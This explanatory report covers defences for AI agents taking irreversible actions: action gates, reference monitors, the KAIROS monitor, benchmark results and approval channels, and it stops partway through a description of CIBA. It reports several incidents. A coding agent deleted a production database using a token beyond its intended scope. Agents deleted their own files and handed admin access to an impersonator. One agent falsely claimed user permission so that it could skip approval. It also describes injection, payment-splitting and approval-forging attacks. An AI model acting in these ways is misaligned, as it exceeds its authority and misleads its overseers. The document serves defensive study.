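# Authorising irreversible actions by AI agents: approval channels, promotion of untrusted data, and when to let an agent act alone

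## Why the text an agent reads must not authorise what it does

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. Some tools let it read a mailbox, web pages or shared files. Others let it act, for example by sending a message, paying a bill, deleting a record or publishing a package. But much of what an agent reads comes from people who have no right to direct it. This report uses *processed content* to mean anything the agent reads while working that may have been written by someone other than its user or its operator (the organisation that deploys it).

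One family of defences uses an *action gate*, a component outside the model that every consequential action must pass before it takes effect. The gate matters most for actions with an *irreversible effect*, a change that nobody can undo once it reaches the outside world or lasting state. The main decision in building a gate is what it should accept as permission.

### An invoice and an email

Take an invented case. A bookkeeper at a small company uses an agent that can reach the company's mailbox, its accounting records and its bank. She types: pay the Harrow Print invoice that came in this week. The invoice is for 4,800 dollars. The accounting records hold a bank account for Harrow, ending in 4417, which the company has paid before. But the mailbox also holds a later email, under Harrow's name, which announces a change of bank and gives an account ending in 9082. The agent finds the invoice,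 reads the email as well, and proposes this call:

`pay(payee="Harrow Print", account="...9082", amount=4800, currency="USD")`

Nothing in the call looks wrong. Harrow is a real supplier, the amount matches, and the bookkeeper did ask for the payment. But the call would be identical whether Harrow had moved banks or a thief had written the email, so inspecting it cannot show whether it will make the payment she wants or lose the money.

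The thief's email would be a *prompt injection*, which is text planted in content the agent processes to steer it towards actions its user did not ask for. The email needs only a false fact in the right place, not the planted command ("ignore your instructions") that people tend to picture. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), a design for a gate around coding agents, lists inserting untrusted values into trusted arguments among an attacker's goals, along with stealing data, making changes that no trusted person requested, and gaining footholds that persist into later sessions.

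### One stream of text

Nobody can count on the model to tell the bookkeeper's words from the email's, for reasons Bhattarai and Vu (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. In a typical agent, software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which a model computes. The model applies the same learned function to all of them. The markers that show where a user's turn begins are also tokens, and an outsider can write text that imitates them. Position and formatting offer statistical hints about who wrote what, but nothing in the sequence carries a mark of origin that can't be forged.

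Bhattarai and Vu state this as a theorem. Suppose a system uses only a string's content to decide whether it counts as a command. The system must accept some strings as commands, or the user couldn't get anything done. An attacker who writes into the same stream can shape text until it falls on the command side of whatever boundary the model has learned, so a command can be forged with some probability above zero. The proof is only a sketch. It doesn't estimate that probability, and it assumes that an attacker can imitate or outweigh cues such as position, which is an empirical question.

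Training can reduce the rate of successful attacks, perhaps by a lot, but it cannot guarantee that none will succeed. Payments need that guarantee because the attacker chooses the input and can usually try again. Hempel and colleagues point to a public challenge in which participants defeated deployed defences once they could iterate. A second model that monitors the first has the same weakness if it reads the same input.

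Databases had the same problem decades ago, when attackers typed database commands into web forms and programs pasted the input into their queries and ran it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the data through separate channels, so the database doesn't run data as commands. Bhattarai and Vu want the same separation for agents, because they argue that authorisation is a fact about the deployment and cannot be determined from the text. An email can contain the words "approved by the finance director" whether or not the finance director approved anything.

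### The confused deputy

A misled model can do little harm without the authority to act, and this part of the problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

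Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but users had good reasons to write there. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files unprotected. The last time he wrote down the rules for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, but no way to specify which to use for a given write. One mechanism determined which file to write, and another determined whether the compiler could write there. His remedy is the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both names a thing and grants access to it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no token for it to give the compiler.

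The payment agent is in the compiler's position. The company gave it the power to pay, the email supplied the account number, and the bank checks only that the agent has that power. Hempel and colleagues call an injected agent a "confused deputy", Hardy's term, because it stays within its granted authority while violating the intent of its task. A sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach) does not solve this, because the agent is supposed to be able to pay suppliers. A capability would offer more protection. If the agent could pass only a token for "Harrow's account on file", it could not put the number ending in 9082 into the call. If Harrow really had moved accounts, someone with the authority to change the file would have to do so first.

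### Requesting an action and authorising it

The remedy is to let the model request actions freely but have a separate component decide whether to allow them. Bhattarai and Vu describe a process with three phases. First, the model proposes an action from a fixed list of types. A deterministic checker, which contains no language model, then allows or denies the proposal based on who the user is, what the session permits and how the system has labelled the data. If the checker allows it, a trusted adapter makes the real call. A planted email can still change what the model proposes, but it can't change the checker's rule.

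This only works if the checker examines the right things. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls it *authority laundering* when a value that should serve as evidence gains the power to select, trigger or fill in a privileged action. The paper's example is the log of an automated software build, which may be used to identify the file that failed but should not be used to choose an administrator's database command or mark a change as approved. An ordinary format check will not catch this failure because it covers only names and types, and the account number ending in 9082 is well formed. The email is decent evidence that Harrow may have moved banks, but it does not authorise putting that account number in a payment.

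The *authorisation channel* is the route by which permission reaches the gate. If the gate accepted a note from the agent that the bookkeeper had confirmed the new account, the channel would run through the model, and anything the model had read, including the email, could influence the permission.

### Integrity is a separate goal from secrecy

The company needs to ensure that the account number it pays is correct. Keeping account numbers secret would not have protected it, since Harrow prints its own on every invoice. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the source of what is now known as the Biba model, observed that military policy had dealt with who may *observe* information (confidentiality) and proposed to deal with who may *modify* it (integrity) as well. Its example is a database of interstate transport routes that many everyday tasks need to read.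 Very few people should be able to change it, because logistics in a national emergency would depend on it, and no single secrecy level can express both requirements.

The strictest rule in the 1977 report gives every program *s* and every data object *o* an integrity level, *il*. A program may read an object only if *il(s) ≤ il(o)*, and may modify one only if *il(o) ≤ il(s)*. Together, these inequalities imply that no sequence of reads and writes can carry information from a low-integrity object into a higher-integrity one.

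In the invoice example, the rule would protect the money but stop the agent from doing its job, because a program trusted to write to the bank could not read the inbox where the invoices are. MITRE concedes that the policy puts many objects out of reach. A milder version lets a program read anything, but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. After reading the inbox, the agent could not pay anyone until someone restarted it. Gates for agents therefore tend to put *integrity labels*, marks kept outside the model, on individual values, and to allow checked exceptions.

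### The gate as a reference monitor

The standard for what a gate has to be dates from 1972. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a US Air Force panel that worried about malicious users on shared machines. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which validates every access by any program to any data, device or other program against a list of what that user may do. It set these requirements for the mechanism:

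- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

If the payment agent can edit the supplier records the gate relies on, the gate is not tamper-proof in practice, because a planted email could lead the agent to change the account on file and then pay it. If the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, a gate on the payment tool is not always invoked. Hempel and colleagues put their monitor at the edge of a virtual machine for this reason. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has written all cross that edge as the same kinds of file and network operation, and the monitor can hold them until a decision arrives.

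Anderson rejected a commercial operating system of the day as its own monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large. A large language model is far larger, so it fails the same test. Hempel and colleagues let a model rule on doubtful cases, but they keep it outside the trusted core and let it decide only what the written policy has deferred.

A reference monitor enforces a policy but can't improve a bad one. If the policy allows someone to send email, they can still send harmful email. Anderson's panel also assumed that the system could positively identify its users and that its communications were protected. Gates commonly use cryptography for these purposes. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data, designed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. A *message authentication code* is a tag computed from a message and a secret key.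 Anyone who shares the key can use the tag to check that a key-holder produced the message and that nobody has altered it since. A *digital signature* does a similar job with a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so a third party can verify the signer without being able to sign. These methods are useful here because they don't depend on interpreting the text, but they also don't show that the signer understood what they signed.

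### AgentDojo, a common yardstick

Researchers often use the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), to test how well defences work in practice. It has four simulated settings: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. At the bank, one user task is to pay a bill saved as a text file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, and plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, so it contributes 144 of the 629 pairs in the first version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

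Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the simulated world afterwards, for example to check whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too. The main figures are the attack success rate, which is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal comes about, and benign utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. A third, utility under attack, is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect security score, so the figures need to be read together.

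The 2024 model scores are out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four settings. In the original paper, a simple defence, in which the model picks its tools before it sees any untrusted data, cut attack success to 7.5%. This defence cannot help with tasks such as paying an invoice, where the tools the task requires are also enough for the attack. That was true of 17% of the cases.

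More recently, Hempel and colleagues report that their monitor reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of benign tasks with the monitor, compared with 82.7% with no defence. When they set the monitor to refuse everything it could not confirm its policy allowed, completion fell by about half, to 42.7%, and attack success did not measurably change.

Low attack scores still warrant some suspicion. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so a low score depends on how hard someone tried to get round the defence. The benchmark's choice of tasks also matters. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer workflows and helpful third-party instructions. A genuine notice of new bank details is one such instruction, and a benchmark with few of them will barely penalise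 a gate for ignoring them all.

### What the gate has to establish

For each proposed call, whoever builds the gate needs an answer to three questions.

1. May this kind of action happen at all?
2. Who authorised this instance of it?
3. Where did its details come from?

A yes to one does not count as a yes to another. Santos-Grueiro similarly requires separate authority for the event, each protected field and the effect, all tied to the same action. In the invoice case, company policy allows payments to suppliers, the bookkeeper asked for this one, and the payee and amount match the invoice she meant. But the account number came from an email that anyone could have sent, which is reason enough for the gate to refuse the call.

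## Choosing which actions to gate, and how long they can be held

The gate can stop a payment to the account ending in 9082 only if the payment has to pass through it, so whoever builds the gate should start by listing every way the agent can affect the outside world.

### Find every route

In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms, lost its production database when a coding agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and deleted the volume to try to fix a credential mismatch. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also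 delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's written rules prohibited guessing, and also prohibited running destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked, but they did not prevent the deletion.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the token and the call. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's dashboard already held such deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the agent used an older programming interface that carried them out at once. Railway later recovered the data. When Crane wrote, before the recovery, the newest backup he could restore was three months old and his customers were facing a Saturday without their bookings. The two disagree about how much the token was to blame. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token to one task, whereas Abdelwahab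 says narrower tokens existed but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

A list of the agent's official tools would have missed that route. It is safer to start from the credentials the agent can find and the systems its machine can reach. The bookkeeper's agent has a payment tool, but it might also have a browser with a saved bank login. It could edit the supplier records that the next payment will rely on, or email a colleague to ask for the payment. It could also write a script to do any of these things.

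The company can eliminate some of these routes by removing the saved login, blocking the bank's website from the agent's machine, and replacing broad tokens with ones that cover a single task. The routes that the agent needs must run through the gate, which should hold the bank credential so that the agent cannot pay without going through it. Hempel and colleagues' monitor, KAIROS, avoids part of the work of listing routes by enclosing the whole agent in a virtual machine with only a file channel, a network channel and a channel to the user. But someone still has to make sure that the machine has no other way out.

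### Sort actions by when they become final

The next step is to sort the remaining actions by the kind of effect they have. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe an approval gateway called Agent Step-Up, which uses the classes read, write, delete, send, pay, execute and administer, plus one for network access. A class gives each action a sensible default. How long the gate can hold an action depends on when its effect becomes irreversible, as in these examples for the bookkeeper's agent:

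| Action | Class | When it becomes irreversible | How to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | read | Usually never | No need |
| Change Harrow's account on file | write | When a payment relies on it | Write to a copy first |
| Delete an old invoice | delete | When the last copy goes | Mark it now, delete it days later |
| Email Harrow | send | When the message leaves the company | Keep it in an outbox |
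| Pay Harrow | pay | When the bank makes the transfer | Keep back the request |
| Run a script | execute | When one of the script's effects gets out | Hold each effect separately |
| Add a user to the bank account | administer | When the new user can act | Wait for a decision |

The builder can't decide whether to gate an action from its class alone. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible from the dashboard but immediate through the older interface, so the builder has to check each route separately. Reads also need care, because fetching a web page sends a request to a stranger's server, and the address in that request can carry private data.

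When an action is final only because of how a service implements it, the service can often add a delay. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours. In Abdelwahab's simplified code for this, the program sets a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled. The delay helps only if someone notices in time and the agent can't cancel it. A bank transfer may have no such delay, and then the gate's decision is the last chance to stop it.

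### Propose, decide, execute

The simplest gate decides on each action as it arrives, as in Bhattarai and Vu's three-phase process, in which the model proposes an action, a deterministic checker allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter executes it if allowed. They define the checker over a finite set of action types *A*, each with typed parameters. A function *σ(a, params, ctx)* returns either *allow* or *deny* for an action *a*, its parameters and its context, such as the user's identity and the session. The model only fills in a form, which the adapter turns into the real bank call once the form is approved.

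The company could have a rule that allows a payment only if the account matches the one on file for that supplier and the amount is below a limit. The checker would then block the payment to 9082, however persuasive the email is.

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. If *σ* is deterministic, contains no language model, and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside *A*, or one for which *σ* returns *deny*. The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, but it is useful for identifying which assumptions the builder should check. Mediation was incomplete in the PocketOS deletion, so even a perfect checker on the agent's official tools would never have received the call.

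The theorem does not guarantee that the rule is good. If the company's rule allowed any payment below 5,000 dollars, the checker would approve the 4,800-dollar payment to the thief and the theorem would still hold. Bhattarai and Vu state explicitly that they guarantee authorisation, not good behaviour. They report no measurements but propose targets, including blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and keeping the median delay below 50 milliseconds.

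A checker of this kind must immediately give one of only two answers, which is a problem when an attack and ordinary work begin the same way.

### Holding an action until there is more evidence

Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent setting up a code repository. A web guide includes instructions to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a set of changes. Many legitimate guides do the same, so refusing every hook would disrupt ordinary work. But this hook steals a private key, and nothing distinguishes it from a legitimate one until it runs.

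KAIROS therefore adds a third answer. For each effect, the monitor can *release* it, *refuse* it or *defer* it. It goes through these checks in order:

1. If one of the operator's rules forbids the effect, refuse it.
2. Check that the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source.
3. Check that any sensitive data in the effect may go to its destination.

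The monitor releases the effect if it passes both of the later checks and defers it otherwise. An email's recipient address must come from a trusted source, but its body need not, because a summary of a web page has to contain text from the page.

How the monitor holds a deferred effect depends on what the effect would change. The monitor can *stage* a file change by applying it to a copy that only the agent can see. It can *stall* a request to an outside party, such as posting a message, and give the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the request has to *block* until there is a decision.

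After the monitor defers an action, the agent keeps working on a state that the monitor may later discard. In the example, the monitor stages the hook, and the agent's next commit runs it inside the virtual machine. The hook tries to send the key out, and the policy blocks the attempt. Because of that attempt, the monitor discards the staged hook before it reaches the real repository. The monitor cannot erase the stand-in replies from the agent's context, so it has to tell the agent when a held action did not happen.

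Deferred effects go to an *approver*, the person or model that answers approval requests. Hempel and colleagues call this a decision oracle. It rules only on what the policy has deferred, so it can't override a refusal. By default, the approver is a language model without tools that receives the user's task, the history of actions, and the content behind the deferred effect. If its answer is unreadable or the call to it fails, KAIROS treats that as a refusal. This is called *failing closed*, which means that the gate refuses an action whenever it can't complete a check.

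Suppose the company runs its invoice agent this way and declares its accounting records trusted but not its inbox. The monitor releases a payment to Harrow's account ending in 4417, which matches the records, but stalls a payment to the one ending in 9082, which doesn't. While that payment is held, the agent might mark the invoice as paid in a staged copy of the ledger. If the approver refuses the payment, the monitor discards that entry too.

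Waiting is much less useful here than it was for the hook, because nothing the agent does after proposing the payment will reveal who owns the account. The approver needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a call to Harrow on a number the company already had.

### How well KAIROS works

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo and two benchmarks that build on it. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks where the agent finds out what to do as it goes. In AutoDojo, an attacking model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence.

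| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, KAIROS | Benign tasks completed, undefended | Benign tasks completed, KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The strict setting, which refuses everything the monitor would otherwise defer to the approver, did not stop a measurably larger share of AgentDojo attacks, but it cut benign task completion to 42.7%. So the approver adds little security beyond what the fixed policy provides, but it lets more benign tasks finish. In benign runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the approver, which wrongly refused only one of the rest. CaMeL, a rival design that turns the user's request into a program before reading anything untrusted, let through even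 fewer attacks (0.2%) but completed only 38.0% of benign tasks.

Holding effects reduces utility more on longer tasks. On AgentDyn with attacks present, the agent completed 37.1% of user tasks with KAIROS, against 55.5% with no defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The computing overhead is small by comparison. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, and calls to the approver raise token use by 17.7% in benign runs and by 33.6% under attack.

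These results have several limitations. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once and took the undefended figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo from the benchmarks' own papers. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter stood in for the virtual machine, and the attacks tested the policy and the approver but not the boundary. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, so someone who knows the design could probably exceed its 8.8% success rate. The attacks that still worked exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, because the approver treated that instruction as the user's permission.

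KAIROS also depends on Hempel and colleagues' assumption that the agent may obey an injection completely but does not deliberately disguise values to hide their origin. The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text at the boundary. It lowercases each steering value, removes the spaces and looks for an exact match among the values from trusted sources.

If the agent rewrites a trusted account number, the match fails and the monitor defers a legitimate payment, which is inconvenient but safe. If the agent disguises a private key before sending it, the match also fails, but the monitor may then release the secret. Even a fully adversarial agent can't get an effect past the boundary unless the monitor releases it, but the monitor might release one it should have held.

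Matching can also fail without any disguise, because an attacker's value that is identical to a trusted one passes as trusted. An email could persuade the agent to pay Harrow's money to another supplier, and the payment would pass the check if the agent had read that supplier's account in the records. To prevent this, the operator would also need a rule tying each account to its payee.

### When small actions add up

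Many companies don't want to review every payment, so they set a threshold. Suppose a company lets its agent make any payment below 1,000 dollars without asking. A single payment of 4,800 dollars would need approval, but five payments of 960 dollars would not. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a *cumulative sum violation*, in which each action complies with the limit but their total exceeds it. A checker that keeps no record of past actions cannot detect this, so the gate has to keep a running total.

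In scripted tests of Agent Step-Up, Kodathala and colleagues found that splitting a payment succeeded every time without a cumulative limit and never with one. By default, the gateway allows a user's agents five effects or 200 dollars per 600 seconds, not counting reads. Anything beyond that needs a new approval, even if the user has preapproved similar actions.

That default is looser than it looks. A day has 86,400 seconds, so it contains 144 windows of 600 seconds:

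200 dollars × (86,400 ÷ 600) = 28,800 dollars a day.

An attacker could take 4,800 dollars in just under four hours by making 24 payments of 200 dollars, one every ten minutes. The short window limits how fast the money goes, but only a daily cap limits the daily total. With a cap of 1,000 dollars, the company could lose at most 1,000 dollars a day without someone approving a payment. The cap covers cases that Agent Step-Up's other triggers miss. One of those triggers, for first-time recipients, should catch the first payment to the account ending in 9082.

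The company should also count the total against its bank account, because an agent could reset a per-session total by opening a new session. Kodathala and colleagues found a related gap in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, where a spending budget is cumulative only if the developer who installs it stores past payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget will both pass, even if together they exceed it. *AGATE* (2026), another gate design, gives a permission both a per-call limit and a cumulative one, and deducts from the cumulative allowance when it approves a call, before the tool runs. If it cannot read the amount in a request, the permission does not cover that request.

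Some harmful combinations of actions can't be caught by counting a total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that may send a report to an auditor. A planted vendor note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report file before sending it. Sending the file is still permitted, but it now discloses data the user meant to withhold, and a request to approve the sending would not show that.

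To catch this, the gate has to consider what the earlier steps put in the file. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) holds a task's outside effects together and checks the combined flow before releasing any of them. KAIROS makes each file inherit the labels of everything the agent read before writing it, so a report written after reading sensitive invoices counts as sensitive too. Nobody knows yet how well these methods work against a determined attacker because, as Hempel and colleagues point out, no existing benchmark includes attacks made up of individually legitimate steps.

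## Choosing a channel that processed content cannot reach

When the gate holds the payment to the account ending in 9082, someone has to decide whether it goes out, and that decision has to reach the gate. Many products ask for approval in the agent's own chat window. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. But an approval protects the company only if the thief who wrote the email can't produce it too.

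### The reachability test

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala et al., October 2026), the study behind the Agent Step-Up gateway, uses a test from ordinary logins. A password and a one-time code count as two factors because a thief who steals one still lacks the other. If the user types both into the same fake login page, the thief gets both, so they are only one factor against that thief. An extra step therefore adds security only if it happens somewhere the attacker can't reach.

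For an agent, the builder starts by listing everything it can read, write or run. The study's definition covers the agent's memory and context, every tool it can call and every output it reads. It also covers the agent's chat with the user, the machine it runs on, and any credentials stored there. The builder then assumes that an attacker controls all of this, and asks whether the attacker could do any of the following:

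- *read* a valid approval, or reconstruct one;
- *forge* one without the user;
- *answer* the request, because the agent can write to the channel that carries the reply;
- *overlay* the request, by changing what the user sees;
- *redirect* an approval to a different action;
- *replay* an approval, so that it works twice or in another session.

An approval channel fails if the agent can give the approval itself, and some respected security measures fail this way. A *passkey*, a private signing key that a device holds for one website, normally counts as strong protection, but one stored on the agent's own machine gives no independence from the agent. Neither does an authenticator app if the agent can read its secret. A one-time code on the user's phone is out of the agent's reach until she types it into the chat. The agent can then use it to approve any action, because the code isn't tied to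 a specific one.

Kodathala and colleagues defined twelve attacks on approval steps and ran them against Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an approval design from Microsoft, and the user prompts in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They also audited ten toolkits that developers use to build agents. For comparison, they built a defence called Agent Step-Up, whose gateway runs on a different host from the agent. When a call needs approval, the agent receives only an opaque identifier. The gateway sends the approval page directly to the user's phone and, after the phone signs, executes its own stored copy of the call.

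The 27,108 scripted trials and 609 AgentDojo pairs used simulated approvers with error rates the researchers assumed, and a separate experiment used language models. The study is good evidence about which routes are open to an attacker, but because no people acted as approvers, it provides no evidence about how often people would notice an attack.

Nine of the ten toolkits have a built-in approval step, and all nine fail the reachability test. Eight fail by definition because their approval code runs in the agent's own process, so Kodathala and colleagues don't count those results as measurements. They judged the ninth, OpenClaw, from its released code. How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can run shell commands might be able to tamper with another program on its machine, but one that can only call a payment function probably can't. The test is deliberately pessimistic,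 but the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with a token nobody meant it to use.

The bookkeeper's agent can read and send company email, edit accounting records and write in its chat with her. That rules out an emailed reply, an "approved" field in the records, or a "yes" in the chat as approval. An app on her phone might still work, if the agent has no access to the phone.

### Asking the suspect to confirm

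*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent checks someone's identity from inside its own channels. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and the ability to run commands. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it.

In one case, someone used the owner's display name and opened a private channel with the agent. The agent relied on the name and tone to treat this person as its owner, then deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. In another, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

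The two studies disagree about a case in which a pair of agents received a manipulative email. The agents distrusted it and checked with their owner through the owner's chat account, which might also have been compromised. Shapira and colleagues list this among the attacks that failed. Kodathala and colleagues treat it as a warning, because the agents used the account under suspicion to verify that same account. The agents did reject the email, but their check would also have passed if the attacker had controlled the account.

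This exploratory exercise looked for failures, so it doesn't measure how often they occur. But as Shapira and colleagues point out, a single counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. Asking again over the same channel doesn't help either, because the attacker can answer that question too. If the bookkeeper's agent replied to the email about Harrow's new account to ask whether it was genuine, the thief would confirm that it was.

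### Comparing the candidates

The table applies the test to six channels. Kodathala and colleagues tried versions of the chat reply, the window and the passkey. The entries for a second person and an authenticated service are based only on reasoning.

| Channel | What it resists | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's own chat | Honest mistakes that the user spots | The agent, or anyone else who can post there, can answer | Almost none |
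| A policy written beforehand | Anything the agent reads, if the agent can't edit the policy or the facts it uses | The author didn't foresee the case | Work in advance, and some legitimate actions refused |
| A trusted window on the same machine | False replies and fake prompts from the agent | Other code takes over the display or the mouse | Software to build, and interruptions |
| A passkey on a separate device | All of that, plus a takeover of the agent's machine | An attacker registers the device, or the user approves without reading | A device, registration and waiting |
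| A second person | One approver who is careless, deceived or dishonest | Both people rely on the same false email | Two people's time |
| An authenticated service | Outsiders who pretend to be the service | The service's own records are wrong | Integration work, and it can answer only certain questions |

Of these, only the policy needs no answer from anyone while the agent is working, so there is no reply to forge or screen to overlay. Some designs derive the policy from the user's request, but the company could write one itself, such as the earlier rule about the account on file. The policy shouldn't depend on the agent's description of the situation. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scripted scenarios, the agent skipped approval by falsely claiming that a user had asked it to save something to its memory.

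A second person helps only if they get the request from the gate and check it separately. If the agent writes the request, a thief's email can influence what the colleague reads. If the bookkeeper and her colleague both look at the email announcing the new account, they will probably both believe it, so one of them needs to phone Harrow on the old number.

An authenticated service could be a supplier portal where Harrow logs in to update its own bank details, or a bank's service for checking that a name matches an account. The gate should query the service directly, because an answer relayed by the agent is only as reliable as the agent. Authentication doesn't guarantee that the records are true. If the thief has used Harrow's password to change the bank details, the portal will return the account ending in 9082.

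### The trusted path

The trusted window comes from an older problem in computer security. Any program can draw a convincing login screen and collect the passwords people type into it. In 1985 the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, required systems in its higher classes to have a *trusted path*, a direct connection between the user and the trusted core of the operating system. In class B2 this path covered logging in, and only the user could open it. In class B3 the trusted core could also open it whenever it needed a confirmed connection to the user, and users had to be able to tell it apart from every other path. An approval request from a gate is closer to the B3 version because the gate opens the connection.

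Ordinary desktop systems use parts of this idea. Windows can require people to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before they log in, because the operating system catches those keys before any application can. When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows by default dims the screen and shows the approval prompt on a separate "secure desktop", where ordinary programs can't draw or click.

Hardware wallets and secure signing systems follow the same principle. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a web browser. The approval card appears in the browser's own frame, outside the web page, so the page can't restyle, hide or forge it. If the user does nothing, the browser refuses the action. In tests across 24 scenarios with five open-weight models, between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, depending on the model. With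 the card, no attacks succeeded, the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked no legitimate tasks. However, a program made the approval decisions in place of a person, so these figures assume an approver who follows a fixed rule.

Irshad and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't alter the browser or compromise the operating system. This assumption is reasonable when the agent can only click and type in web pages, but much less safe when the agent can run commands on the machine that displays the card.

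### What a second device adds

Kodathala and colleagues could not measure any benefit from using a separate phone for approval, though security advice often favours one. They compared the full version of Agent Step-Up with a version that showed the same card on the agent's own machine, with no phone and no signature. They ran 28 scripted scenario variants, each with five kinds of simulated approver. The two versions had the same attack success rate in 137 of the 140 combinations, and in every AgentDojo comparison.

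The three cells that differed all came from a scenario in which the agent tries to apply an earlier approval to a new recipient. They differed because the phone version offered the approver an option to allow similar actions in future and the on-host version used in the test didn't, not because of the device.

Approving requests on a phone is safer than approving them in a window on the agent's machine only when an attacker can tamper with that window. The experiments could not have shown this benefit, because they compromised the agent but never the machine's display. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this and report the finding as a negative result. They also leave open whether people read a request more carefully on a separate device, which would take a study with real users to answer.

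Whether the phone is needed therefore depends on what the agent can do to its host. Suppose the agent can run scripts on the bookkeeper's laptop. Code that took over the laptop could change the text in the approval window or click the button for her, but it could not unlock the passkey on her phone. If the agent runs inside a virtual machine, as it does in KAIROS, and the window is outside that machine, the agent would have to escape before it could tamper with the window. A window would then probably be enough for most payments.

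A passkey on a phone also produces a signature that a third party can check later, which would help if the company and its bank disagreed about who approved a payment. But the passkey signs a request without displaying it, so the user has to rely on what the approval page shows her. If the agent can alter that page, keeping the key on another device won't protect her from approving the wrong request.

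### Backchannel authentication

A company that wants approvals on a separate device can use an existing standard, *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually called CIBA. Its intended uses include identifying a caller to a call centre and letting a customer at a shop till approve a payment on their phone. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* includes a profile of CIBA for financial services.

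CIBA separates the device where a request starts from the device where the user approves it. Between them is an identity provider, a service that knows the users and issues access tokens. A program that wants a token is called a client. If the gate is the client, the payment to Harrow would go like this:

1. The gate proves its own identity to the provider and asks for the bookkeeper's approval. It includes a hint about who she is, such as her email address, and can add a short message for her to see.
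2. The provider checks the request and immediately returns an identifier for it, with an expiry time. The identifier has to be random enough that nobody can feasibly guess it.
3. The provider contacts the bookkeeper, typically on her phone. She authenticates there and approves or refuses.
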